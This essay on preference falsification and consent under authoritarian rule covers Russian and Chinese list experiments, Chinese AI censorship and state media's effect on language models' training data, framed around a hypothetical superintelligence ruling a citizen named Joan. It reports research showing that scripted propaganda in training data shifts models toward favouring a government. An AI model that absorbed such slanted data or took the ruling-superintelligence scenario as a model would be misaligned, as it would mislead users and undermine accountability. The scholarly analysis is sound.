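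A good many people may still have falsely claimed to support Putin. In the June 2022 lists of names, his gap was seven points wider than Castro's, but each gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between them has a margin of roughly 12. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no falsification to 19 points of it. At 19 points, Putin's true support would be 65%, and more than half of the people who didn't support him would have said they did. The statement lists show no sign of falsification, but they are no more precise.

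In early 2021, between 20% and 22% of people said directly that they supported Navalny, and list experiments gave estimates between 15% and 23%. If list experiments understate support for everyone, Russians were fairly honest about Putin but underreported their support for Navalny. This is quite possible, because telling an interviewer that you like a man the president has just jailed may seem riskier than saying you disapprove of the president.

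Disguising the question also doesn't correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. Between 43% and 54% of those approached took part in the surveys from 2020 to 2022. In 2024, 85–87% of respondents still expressed approval when Levada asked them directly, according to the Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024).

### Support for the war in Ukraine

Russians who opposed the invasion of Ukraine faced heavy fines and up to 15 years in prison, as Chapkovski and Zakharov (2022) explain in *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war*. Honest answers about the war were therefore probably more dangerous than honest answers about Putin's general performance.

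On April 4, 2022, less than six weeks after the invasion began, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, surveyed 3,000 people on Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small online tasks. Their list combined three harmless items (monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion) with "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68% said they supported the war, while the estimate from the list was 53%. The published article, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), *Solid support or secret dissent?*, used different data and gives 71% and 61%. By these figures, between a quarter and a third of the people who did not support the war said they did.

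The April article has no placebo list, so some of its 15-point gap could be artificial deflation. But Chapkovski and Schaub also split their respondents by willingness to take risks. Among the cautious half, 66% said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list estimate was 46%. Among the bolder half, the two figures were close. Deflation should have affected both halves, unless cautious people are worse at counting list items. This suggests that some cautious respondents were hiding their lack of support, although estimates from half a sample are rough.

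People who got most of their news from television showed the widest gap. When asked directly, 87% of them supported the war, but when the question was hidden in a list, their support was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think people were conforming to what they believed was the accepted view, as well as protecting themselves from the police. If so, a ruler who promised not to punish dissent would still get false answers from people who had learned from television what they were supposed to think.

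The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than Russia as a whole. When Chapkovski and Schaub weighted it by sex, age and education, support rose to 71% on the direct question and 61% on the list, because older and less educated people were more often sincere supporters. They doubt that weighting solves the problem, since online workers may differ from other Russians in unmeasured ways. Because of the wording, some respondents may also have expressed support more to stand by the soldiers than to endorse the invasion. Chapkovski told the German science news service idw that Toloka later began filtering out political surveys, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment there.

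Fellow citizens can punish dissent too. Chapkovski and Zakharov (2023), in *Does voluntary disclosure of polarizing information make polarization deeper?*, paired 797 Russian war supporters with partners who either supported or opposed the war. Each supporter had a dollar and could give the partner up to half of it, or take away the partner's own 50 cents. On average, they gave a little to fellow supporters and took money from opponents, leaving opponents 14.5 cents worse off than fellow supporters. They also took money from partners whose opinion they did not know, who ended up 12 cents worse off than known supporters, so keeping quiet cost almost as much as open dissent. Joan's neighbors might likewise punish her if they could see that she had left the approval survey blank.

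### What 90% approval means in China

Surveys that ask directly usually find that about 90% of Chinese people support the Communist Party, and the party regularly quotes one Harvard series in its propaganda. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several list experiments that give lower figures. The most recent, by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), found that 65–70% of people supported the country's leader, Xi Jinping.

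The two online surveys in China reached about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, with quotas matching the census for age, sex, income and province. In June, 94% said they supported Xi when asked directly. The gap between that figure and the list experiment's estimate implies that about four fifths of the people who did not support him said they did, a far higher rate of falsification than Chapkovski and Schaub found for the war in Ukraine. Support for China's system of government dropped from 86% on the direct question to just over 50% in the list experiment.

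If Chinese respondents undercounted lists as badly as Russians did in Castro's case, most of these gaps would disappear. The result on fear is harder to dismiss. Only 8% of the people who said directly that they would not protest against the government gave fear as the reason, but on the list, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Undercounting would have made the 40% figure smaller. Random clicking could have raised it, since it pulls estimates toward 50%, but about 60% of respondents would have had to click at random to produce the result for Xi, and nearly all of them to produce the result for the system of government.

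The true figures could be even lower. Support was highest for the item that named Xi and lowest for the one that mentioned only the system of government. This might mean that people remained wary even when answering a list on their own phones or computers, or they may have liked Xi better than the system.

Earlier list experiments in China produced different results. Hickel reports that Tang (2016) found trust in the national government only four points lower on a list than on a direct question. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) put trust in national leaders at 62%, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) put confidence in the national government at 66%, and Nicholson and Huang (2022) found 77% support for the central government and 67% for local government. Tang's small gap is weak evidence of honesty because his harmless items included facts an official could check, such as whether someone went to a sports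 match every week, and a person who noticed this would have had little reason to trust the list.

Shen and Truex cite work by Lei and Lu, who told some Chinese respondents that the Communist Party was connected to the survey and found that their answers became no more politically correct. This is limited evidence that respondents answer honestly because, as with the neutral pen in Nicaragua, the result would be the same if people assumed that every survey was connected to the government.

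In 2006, while a national survey was under way, China's leadership purged Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Liangyu. Jiang and Yang (2016) compared Shanghai residents' answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions before and after the purge. Support on the sensitive questions rose sharply, but the measure they built to capture real support fell, so a ruler who looked only at the sensitive questions would have thought the purge had made him more popular.

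### Measuring a taste for majority rule

Some economists avoid political questions. Chen, Putterman and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Gauging Preference for Democracy in Absence of Free Speech*, put people into groups of five and told each group it could win a prize by answering a difficult question correctly. Before seeing the question, each person said whether the group's answer should be the one most members chose or the one chosen by an "authority" the researchers would appoint from the group. The researchers then picked one person at random and followed that person's preference. In the original version, participants earned $18 for taking part and could win another $15, so they had some reason to choose carefully.

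The task does not mention government. Chen and colleagues first gave it to 1,107 people in the United States and Canada who were immigrants, or children of immigrants, from mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. These people could also safely answer political questions, and those who preferred majority decisions in the game were more likely to say they preferred democracy. The researchers then gave the task to 489 people in mainland China without asking them anything openly political. This group chose majority rule less often than a representative American sample did, but more often than emigrants from the mainland who had not moved for political reasons. The views of people who leave a country may therefore not reliably indicate what those who stay believe.

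Participants can't easily falsify a preference if they don't know that anyone is measuring it. A ruler probably couldn't use the task for long, though, because once Joan had read about it she would choose the authority. The task also measures a general attitude, not approval of a particular government. People who expected the authority to be skilled were less inclined to choose the majority, and everyone ruled by a superintelligence would have good reason to expect that. Joan might happily let it answer a quiz question for her group and still want an elected parliament.

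### Does harsher rule widen the gap?

Russia and China are only two countries, and the researchers asked different questions in each. In a review of list experiments that Frye and colleagues cite, Blair, Coppock and Moor found that people in authoritarian countries overstate their support for the regime by 14 points on average. Some of that gap may come from the method, since list experiments can artificially deflate estimates of support.

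Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, compared countries without using lists. He used data from Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public opinion across Africa and asks people who they think sent the interviewer. Among more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries, he compared those who named the government with those who believed the survey was independent. The two groups gave noticeably different answers to questions about the state in the more autocratic countries, but not in the more democratic ones. They answered harmless questions the same way in both sets of countries, which makes it less likely that they were just different kinds of people. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg 2022) extended the analysis to more than 228,000 people in 37 countries.

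A related Afrobarometer paper, *Impact of self-censorship on political party support* (2022), trained an algorithm to predict party support from answers that showed no signs of self-censorship, then used it to re-estimate support where answers did show signs. In nine countries, the ruling party's lead over the opposition changed by more than ten points. In the other countries it hardly changed, and several dominant parties kept a large lead after the correction.

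Shen and Truex found a weaker connection with autocracy. They used the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in nearly 100 countries, to measure how often people avoid a question. For each country, they took the share of "don't know" and missing answers on three questions about the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share on three harmless questions. The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. Most authoritarian countries were within the normal range for democracies, though China had some of the highest scores.

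The scores did not reliably vary with how repressive a government was. They were two to four points lower where the ruler had to win an election, even a very unfair one, as in Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe. Shen and Truex suggest that people who have seen an opposition campaign are more used to voicing disagreement. If they are right, a superintelligence that punished nobody but never faced a rival might still hear less criticism than Mugabe did.

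Shen and Truex's measure is seriously limited because it counts people who say nothing but misses people who lie. If others treat silence as a sign of opposition, as the war supporters in Chapkovski and Zakharov's experiment more or less did, a frightened person will say "I approve" and add nothing to the score. The harshest governments also do not allow such surveys, so North Korea and Syria are missing. The weak link with repression may therefore be partly due to which countries and which behavior Shen and Truex could observe.

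Even so, their evidence counts against the assumption that nearly everyone under authoritarian rule is pretending. It also shows that survey results can be least reliable for the group that looks most loyal. Older Chinese people expressed the most confidence in the government but also avoided the sensitive questions most often, so their measured support may be inflated because critics among them did not answer.

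### Sincere support

All of these list experiments found a good deal of support even when people could hide their answers. At least half of the Chinese respondents backed their leaders or their system of government in every experiment, including those that revealed the widest gaps. Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that scholars from democracies find this hard to accept. He once wrote that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections, but he has since taken it back. He now calls the assumption that autocrats have no popular support "pure ideology".

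Przeworski, who lived under such a regime, thinks scholars pay too much attention to propaganda and too little to what governments deliver. Average incomes in China have grown sixfold since 1978. A former peasant who now has a comfortable city apartment and an income that doubles every five years does not need anyone to tell her she is better off. A superintelligence that cured diseases and ran good schools might earn this kind of approval from far more people than any human autocrat has, and a list experiment would be a fair way to find out whether it had. But this approval would still be only an attitude, which Simmons distinguishes from an act of consent.

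Przeworski also doubts that anyone can say how people would feel under a different system. Perhaps Russians would think less of Putin if they had grown up with a free press, but nobody can check. A list experiment can at best recover the preferences people have now, including any that the government helped to create.

Sincere support can also be fragile. In four Russian surveys, political scientists varied what people learned about how popular Putin was. This changed how many people said they supported him, and list experiments indicated that the change was sincere. Some of his supporters seem to have liked him partly because they thought he was popular. A ruler with that kind of support could lose much of it quickly if people came to believe that others were turning away, even if the falsification rate had been near zero. Kuran's cascades begin with people who already oppose the ruler in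 private, but these Russians would have to change their minds first, as Kurzman thinks many Iranians did in 1978.

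## Chinese censorship software: AI trained on what people dare to write

Even a list experiment requires a ruler to ask people questions. A ruler with enough computing power might instead use machine-learning software, which finds patterns in examples, to read what people already write to friends, colleagues and strangers. But people write with the ruler in mind too, so the software might learn only what they feel safe writing. Nobody has tested this on an AI that governs. The closest test involves the software that finds and removes political posts in China. That software has to learn to recognize dissent in a country where people avoid expressing it.

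### Would AI favor dictators?

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would suit authoritarian governments. He wrote that their desire to concentrate all information and power in one place was their main handicap in the twentieth century, but might become their "decisive advantage" in the twenty-first. They could collect vast amounts of data on what their subjects say and do, then use machine learning to work out what people want and manipulate those desires.

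The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace disputed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. Farrell (2023) summarizes their reply in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Authoritarian governments find it hard to produce good data, because officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it, and software trained on the statistic will learn the manipulated version. Machine learning can also reinforce its own mistakes. If software sends more police to one district, they will record more crimes there, which seems to prove the software right. In a democracy, critics can point this out, but an autocracy has silenced many of the people who would. Farrell concedes that the *Foreign Affairs* article made plausible claims without testing them.

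Who is right probably depends on the kind of data. People can't easily falsify a blood test, and a central government could use cameras to learn of a riot that the local mayor wanted to hide to protect his career. Harari's argument works fairly well for information like this. It works less well for political opinions, because they reach the database only through what people choose to say.

### Ten million posts

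The political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship to test the dispute. Farrell describes an early version of the study, in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. This let him imitate the software that censors use and compare its accuracy under different levels of existing censorship and repression.

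A later version of Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the software became less accurate as repression increased, and that the loss was larger during political crises. Training the software on more posts of the same kind made almost no difference. Training it on what Chinese speakers wrote on Twitter, which the Chinese government does not censor, made it significantly more accurate. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem, in which repression makes people careful about what they write and so removes information that the software needs.

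Training the software on more of the same posts doesn't help. Suppose people in Joan's city complain online about the heating in schools but never about the superintelligence that governs them. A sample of 10,000 posts contains many complaints about heating but no demands for an elected parliament. A sample of ten million contains a thousand times as many complaints about heating and still no such demands. Then a long power cut brings crowds into the streets, and people start writing things they have never written before. Software trained on either sample now has to classify sentences unlike any it learned from. Training it on posts by emigrants who had been demanding a parliament for years would have prepared it better.

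According to the study's earlier abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the crisis result occurs because "people reveal their true preferences" in a crisis. The later abstract omits this explanation, which seems wise, because a crisis can create new pressure to falsify as well as release old opinions, as it did in Iran. A censor needn't distinguish posts written under new pressure from posts that reveal old opinions, since both are unfamiliar to the software and the censor wants to remove both. A ruler who wanted to know what people privately prefer would have to tell them apart.

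Yang's software also had an easier job than estimating consent. It had to recognize forbidden statements that people had written, whereas a ruler looking for consent has to work out what people think when they have written nothing, or have written the opposite of what they believe. Mistakes are also easier to discover in censorship. If the software misses a slogan, the censors can see the slogan spreading and correct the software the next day. If a ruler mistakes Joan's silence for contentment, the ruler may not discover the mistake for years.

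The company's model is also an imperfect standard. It presumably learned from Chinese posts that people had already censored, so it may miss some of the same things as the software Yang was testing. The true loss of accuracy could therefore be larger than he measured.

### A joke about immortality

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people could live to 150. Talk of "150 years old" surged on Chinese social media before the authorities suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

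Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, tells this story in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) to show how far automated censorship now reaches into private conversation. The story also shows that the software can lag behind events, because nobody could have trained it on jokes about Xi's 150th birthday until people had a reason to make them.

Human reviewers once did most of this work, but by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, too many for people to monitor. WeChat, Weibo and other platforms therefore adopted software that scans text, pictures and video as users post them. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyzed one such system that a leading Chinese company developed and sold.

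People responded with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the forbidden ones. Law explains that the platforms still need human reviewers to decide ambiguous cases. Leaked documents show that the surveillance systems China exports also rely on people, with software flagging suspicious traffic and human analysts reviewing the alerts and adjusting the software's sensitivity. It isn't clear that AI has made censorship or surveillance cheaper. A Taiwanese institute put China's spending on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

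Law considers foreign data less useful to a censor than Farrell does. People who can speak freely on Twitter don't need the puns that people use on Weibo, so their posts are only partly useful as examples. He mentions simulations in which the foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, because software can improve significantly and still perform worse than it would have if people had never censored themselves.

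Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors more coded language to learn from. People who followed this advice would be changing their behavior to influence what an AI learns, like the people in Treiman's experiments who rejected unfair offers. But the advice could backfire if censors lack examples of open criticism, as Yang's study suggests, because plain criticism from abroad would provide those examples.

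Censors may also have an easier time now than when Yang began. Developers usually train today's language models on a large part of the public internet before anyone adapts them to a particular job. That training data probably includes a good deal of uncensored Chinese writing, which gives the models some of the advantage that Yang's software gained from Twitter. Current models are also likely to be better at recognizing puns.

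### One dissident in ten thousand

Software that looks for dangerous people can mistakenly flag someone harmless or miss a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that every ruler who uses such software has to choose between these mistakes. Lowering the score at which the software flags a person will catch more opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it will do the opposite.

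They give the example of software that is 99% accurate in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. A city of a million people would contain 100 threats, and the software would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a threat. The police could pursue all 10,098 people and anger thousands of them, or ignore the alerts they had paid for.

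Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true only if the error rate stays the same. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million, it would raise about one false alarm in the whole city. Their argument therefore depends on their other reasons for expecting errors to persist. They argue, for example, that people change their behavior once they know which signs the software looks for, and that officials manipulate its inputs.

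China's pandemic health app is their clearest example of manipulation. It gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to protest after a corruption scandal, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. Anyone who later used the health data without knowing this would have counted some of these customers as infection risks.

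In November of that year, protesters against the pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. They didn't need to write anything, because everybody already knew what they could not say. Software that searched for forbidden words would have found none on the sheets. On December 7 the government announced the largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of sudden tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash" and think it shows that the system had been collecting grievances without resolving them.

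They also use Kuran's theory to explain why surveillance can look more successful than it is. People who think AI sees everything will hide opinions it could never have detected. If Joan believes the superintelligence can read her mood from the way she types, she will be careful even in a note to her sister, whether or not she is right. A ruler that advertises its surveillance therefore gives people more reason to hide the opinions it wants to observe. If people later see it make an obvious mistake, many may stop being careful at the same time.

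A poorly informed ruler can still stay in power. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the protests in Iran in January 2026, which spread to all 31 provinces despite AI-equipped street cameras. The government survived by shooting people, and may have killed more than 30,000. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about a ruler who doesn't need human soldiers for such killings. In a passage that Truex quotes, he suggests that AI could remove the limits that human enforcers place on how inhumane an autocracy can be.

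Software errors are much less of a problem for a ruler that wants to measure consent than for one that wants to find dissidents. People willing to organize a protest are rare, but people who privately oppose the ruler may not be. Suppose 40% of the city's million people oppose the ruler, and software that is 99% accurate tries to identify them. It correctly flags 396,000 opponents and wrongly flags 6,000 supporters. Its total of 402,000 is very close to the true 400,000, even though it misclassifies 10,000 people.

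The ruler would still have to know that the software was 99% accurate. To check that, it would need people whose private opinions it already knew, and there are very few of them in a frightened population. If it checked the software against what people say publicly, the software could get a perfect score by predicting that Joan will tick "strongly approve".

### What the government adds

Censorship and fear remove some writing from the training data, and governments add propaganda to it. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, observes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so software that learns Chinese has to learn much of it from websites the government controls. Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million entries, while Baidu Baike, the approved alternative, has over 27 million. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*,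 write that data from free countries helps autocracies censor, and that propaganda from autocracies affects AI in free countries.

Waight, Yang and colleagues measured the second effect in six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous amount of writing. The researchers first looked for Chinese government material in CulturaX, a public collection that developers use to train such models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's ideas.

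About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest came from elsewhere on the internet, so a developer who removed official sources would have missed them.

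Companies don't publish their commercial models' training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the material. They took 20-word phrases typical of it, gave each model the first ten words and asked it for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese writing online.

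The next study came closest to showing cause and effect. The researchers took Llama 2, a small model that anyone can modify and that was trained on little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on government-scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and on random Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on the other two collections also made the answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

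In commercial models, the influence showed up as answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in both languages, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants judge which answer favored the Chinese government more. The assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

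The effect also appeared in larger models. Another AI judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Four models from two companies are too few to establish a rule, and all four are now old, but the researchers report that they replicated the language difference with the newest models available at publication.

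The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favorably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people in countries with a censored press may differ from people elsewhere in other ways, such as how much they like their governments. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study could have other explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all six together.

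### If a model answered for Joan's neighbors

Suppose the superintelligence replaces its approval survey with a language model trained on everything people in Joan's city have written, and prompts the model to answer as a typical chemistry teacher would. The model has learned public preferences, so it outputs "strongly approve". That answer would match the old survey, but the match would be no better evidence of private approval than the match between answers recorded with the neutral pen and the Sandinista pen was in Nicaragua.

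Removing the ruler's own announcements from the training data would help only partly, because posts by people who falsify their preferences would remain. Imagine 100 posts about the ruler, of which 50 repeat its announcements. Of the other 50, sincere supporters wrote 30, opponents pretending to be supporters wrote 18, and opponents speaking honestly wrote two. In the full training data, 98% of the posts are favorable. Without the announcements, 48 of the remaining 50 posts, or 96%, are still favorable, although only 60% of the people who wrote them support the ruler.

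The ruler might instead compare the model's answers in different languages, as Waight and colleagues did. But a model's Chinese and English answers, unlike the answers that the three pens recorded, draw on the writing of quite different people, many of whom have never lived in China. The gap between the answers shows that language matters, but it can't be converted into a falsification rate.

A test of political neutrality would also not show whether a model can estimate how many people hold each view, because a model can treat both sides of an argument fairly without that ability. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness.

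Chinese censorship software and current chatbots are a poor guide to the limits of what AI could do. The chatbots in these studies repeated patterns from their training data, whereas a superintelligence would know that frightened people falsify their preferences and could look for signs of it. It might notice that Joan praises the ruler only in stock phrases, or that her posts became blander in the year her son applied to university. But if Joan and a sincere supporter wrote exactly the same things, even a superintelligence couldn't tell from their writing alone which of them was sincere.

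## East Germans after 1990 and Chinese textbooks: when a ruler changes private preferences

Suppose Joan's son was four when the superintelligence took power. He has been through its schools and has never heard anyone argue for an elected parliament. He ticks "strongly approve" on the approval survey on his phone, and he means it. A secret ballot, a list experiment or a perfect reading of his brain would record the same answer. He isn't falsifying his preference, but if the ruler's schools gave him this opinion, the ruler can hardly cite it as independent evidence that the son consents.

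Many governments have tried to shape their subjects' preferences, and researchers have measured how well this worked in East Germany and China.

### What East Germans went on wanting

Germany was divided from 1945 to 1990, and afterwards all Germans lived under the West's institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used this history to test whether communism had changed what people wanted from the state. A large household survey had asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". They counted anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as East German, even if that person had since moved.

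Living under an intrusive state for forty-five years seems to have made East Germans favor a larger role for the state, rather than turning them toward the free market. In 1997 they were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to give the state most or all of the responsibility. The gap was much larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. Depending on the question, it was between 3 and 11 points for those born after 1975 and between 21 and 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

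Self-interest explains some of this, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for these transfers, the gap shrank by about a quarter.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. About two thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones growing up. At that pace, East and West Germans would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification, by about 2030 at the latest. This projection now looks too optimistic, because the gap was still there when the questions were asked again in 2017, and people who had answered all three times had barely converged since 2002. At the later pace, agreement on state support for the sick would take roughly another century. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with Eastern parents were keener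 on state support for families and the old.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that the two halves already differed before the division. The Allies drew the dividing line along old provincial borders. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4% in those that became West Germany. After the division, about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked state control presumably had more reason to go.

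Communism therefore probably didn't cause the whole gap, but older differences don't easily explain the rest of the pattern. If East Germans had inherited their views from the 1920s, the gap should be widest among people who grew up then. But on some questions, support for the state peaked among East Germans born between 1931 and 1945, who had spent their whole adult lives under communism until 1990. It is also unclear why people who had held these views since before communism, or had stayed in the East because of them, would start to give them up once communism ended.

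The former ruling party's defeat in March 1990 had shown that these preferences did not amount to loyalty. Even East Germans who later recalled joining the protests of 1989 and 1990 had been more favorable to the state than West Germans on four of the five questions in 1997. They had helped bring down a government but kept some of its ideas about what governments are for, much as the apprentices in Friedrich's surveys gave up Marxism-Leninism but remained atheists. A superintelligence might likewise teach people to want the things it is best at supplying, such as reliable hospitals, without making them want it as their ruler.

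### A new textbook, one province at a time

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high-school politics textbooks to change students' political views. One textbook author wrote that the book would "influence an entire generation of young people". In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether the textbooks had changed students' views.

The provinces adopted the new books in different years, starting with students entering high school, while those already there kept the old books. In a province that switched in 2008, students who entered in 2007 and 2008 were only a year apart in age but studied different material for three years. The one-year gap could also affect their attitudes, so the researchers made the same comparison in provinces that did not switch that year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the younger group's trust in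 officials is 0.3 points higher than the older group's in the province that switched and 0.1 points higher in the others. The new books then account for the remaining 0.2 points.

In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94% correctly identified the cover of the textbook their province should have given them. The new textbooks changed students' views as intended on some subjects but not on others.

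| What the government wanted students to believe | What the new textbooks did |
|---|---|
| Officials are trustworthy and bribery is uncommon | Raised trust and lowered estimates of bribery |
| China has its own form of democracy, with limits | Made China seem more democratic and unlimited democracy less attractive |
| Markets need correction by the state | Increased skepticism about free markets |
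| All ethnic groups share one Chinese identity | No clear effect |
| The environment deserves protection | No clear effect, with answers leaning slightly the other way |

When the new textbooks changed attitudes, the shift was typically 10–20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people without the desired view who would hold it if they studied the new book. The median rate across the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research estimated a rate of 3–8% for Fox News in the United States. Peking University's students have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, so other students might be easier to persuade. But other students might also be harder to persuade, because Peking University's are unusually good at learning what is in their textbooks.

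The students may have learned what to say instead of changing their minds. Comparing students who used the old and new textbooks cancels out fear if both groups were equally afraid, but it doesn't rule out that the new textbook taught students which answers were now acceptable. Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to think the change was sincere. Students' answers did not cluster on one approved response, and about 65% rated their trust in local government at the midpoint or lower. The effect was no larger among cautious students than among bold ones, whereas cautious Russians hid their views of the war. Students who had used the new textbook were also less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets.

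The evidence would be stronger with a list experiment, since other Chinese people have apparently hidden much of what they think in online surveys. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored the first survey. Most of the effects went in the same direction, but the one on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders did not. The survey also avoided direct questions about the Communist Party and multi-party elections. It shows that a government can raise people's trust in its officials, but not that it can make them consent to its rule.

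### How objections disappear

Fear can also change private preferences without any textbook. Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how falsification can eventually change them. Nobody has time to investigate every public question, so people form many of their opinions from what they hear others say. Someone who hides a preference usually has to hide the facts and arguments behind it too, because mentioning them would give her away. As more people do this, criticism drops out of conversation, and those who rely on conversation never learn what they would need to know to object.

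Kuran distinguishes unthinkable ideas, which people have but dare not admit to, from unthought ideas, which no longer occur to them. An unthinkable idea can become unthought as one generation replaces another. Kuran uses this to help explain why India's caste system lasted so long, even among people it treated badly.

Joan remembers that parliament once forced a minister to publish hospital death rates he had tried to hide. She has never told her son, because he might repeat it at school. He doesn't know that a government can be made to answer questions, so he doesn't find it odd that his own government never has to. He probably wouldn't learn this from a language model trained on what people dare to write, either.

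If the falsification rate is 90%, the ruler's 94% approval means that only 40% of Joan's generation sincerely support the ruler. Suppose that 80% of the next generation do, because many of them have never heard the objections. If the remaining 20% falsify at the same rate as before, approval is 98%. Just by penalizing honesty, the ruler has doubled sincere support, although measured approval has risen by only four points.

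Kuran's evidence for this is mostly historical, and nobody has isolated the effect as cleanly as Cantoni and colleagues isolated the effect of the textbooks. The effect should also be weaker where people can hear criticism from outside. Many East Germans watched West German television, for example, but people under a world government would have no foreign broadcasts to watch.

### The fox and the grapes

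Joan knows the objections, but she may stop caring about them. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, a want that has adjusted to what is available. After ten years without a parliament, Joan might no longer miss it, and might mainly remember the shouting and the late budgets.

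Elster thinks this happens without the person noticing. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, which he regards as compatible with autonomy. He also contrasts it with learning from experience. If Joan had lived under both systems and concluded that the superintelligence governed better, she would have a reason for her preference that did not depend on parliament being unavailable.

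One way to tell these apart is to make the lost option available again, because an adaptive preference will then tend to reverse, while one based on experience will tend to last. East Germans' support for state provision changed slowly and incompletely after 1990, which looks more like the result of habit or learned beliefs than of an adaptive preference. If they had favored state provision only because they could not get anything else, most should have changed their minds soon after 1990. The superintelligence could apply this test to Joan only by making a return to parliamentary government a real possibility.

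Elster doubts that rulers can produce resignation at will. People often resign themselves to their circumstances unprompted, and the ruler benefits. If that happened to Joan, the superintelligence would be less to blame than if it had indoctrinated her. But her contentment would still be weak evidence of what she would choose if she had a choice.

### Williams's test

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, published in 2005 after his death, that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it is "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". He called this the critical theory principle. Under this principle, if Joan's son approves of the superintelligence because of its schools, his approval does not help justify its rule.

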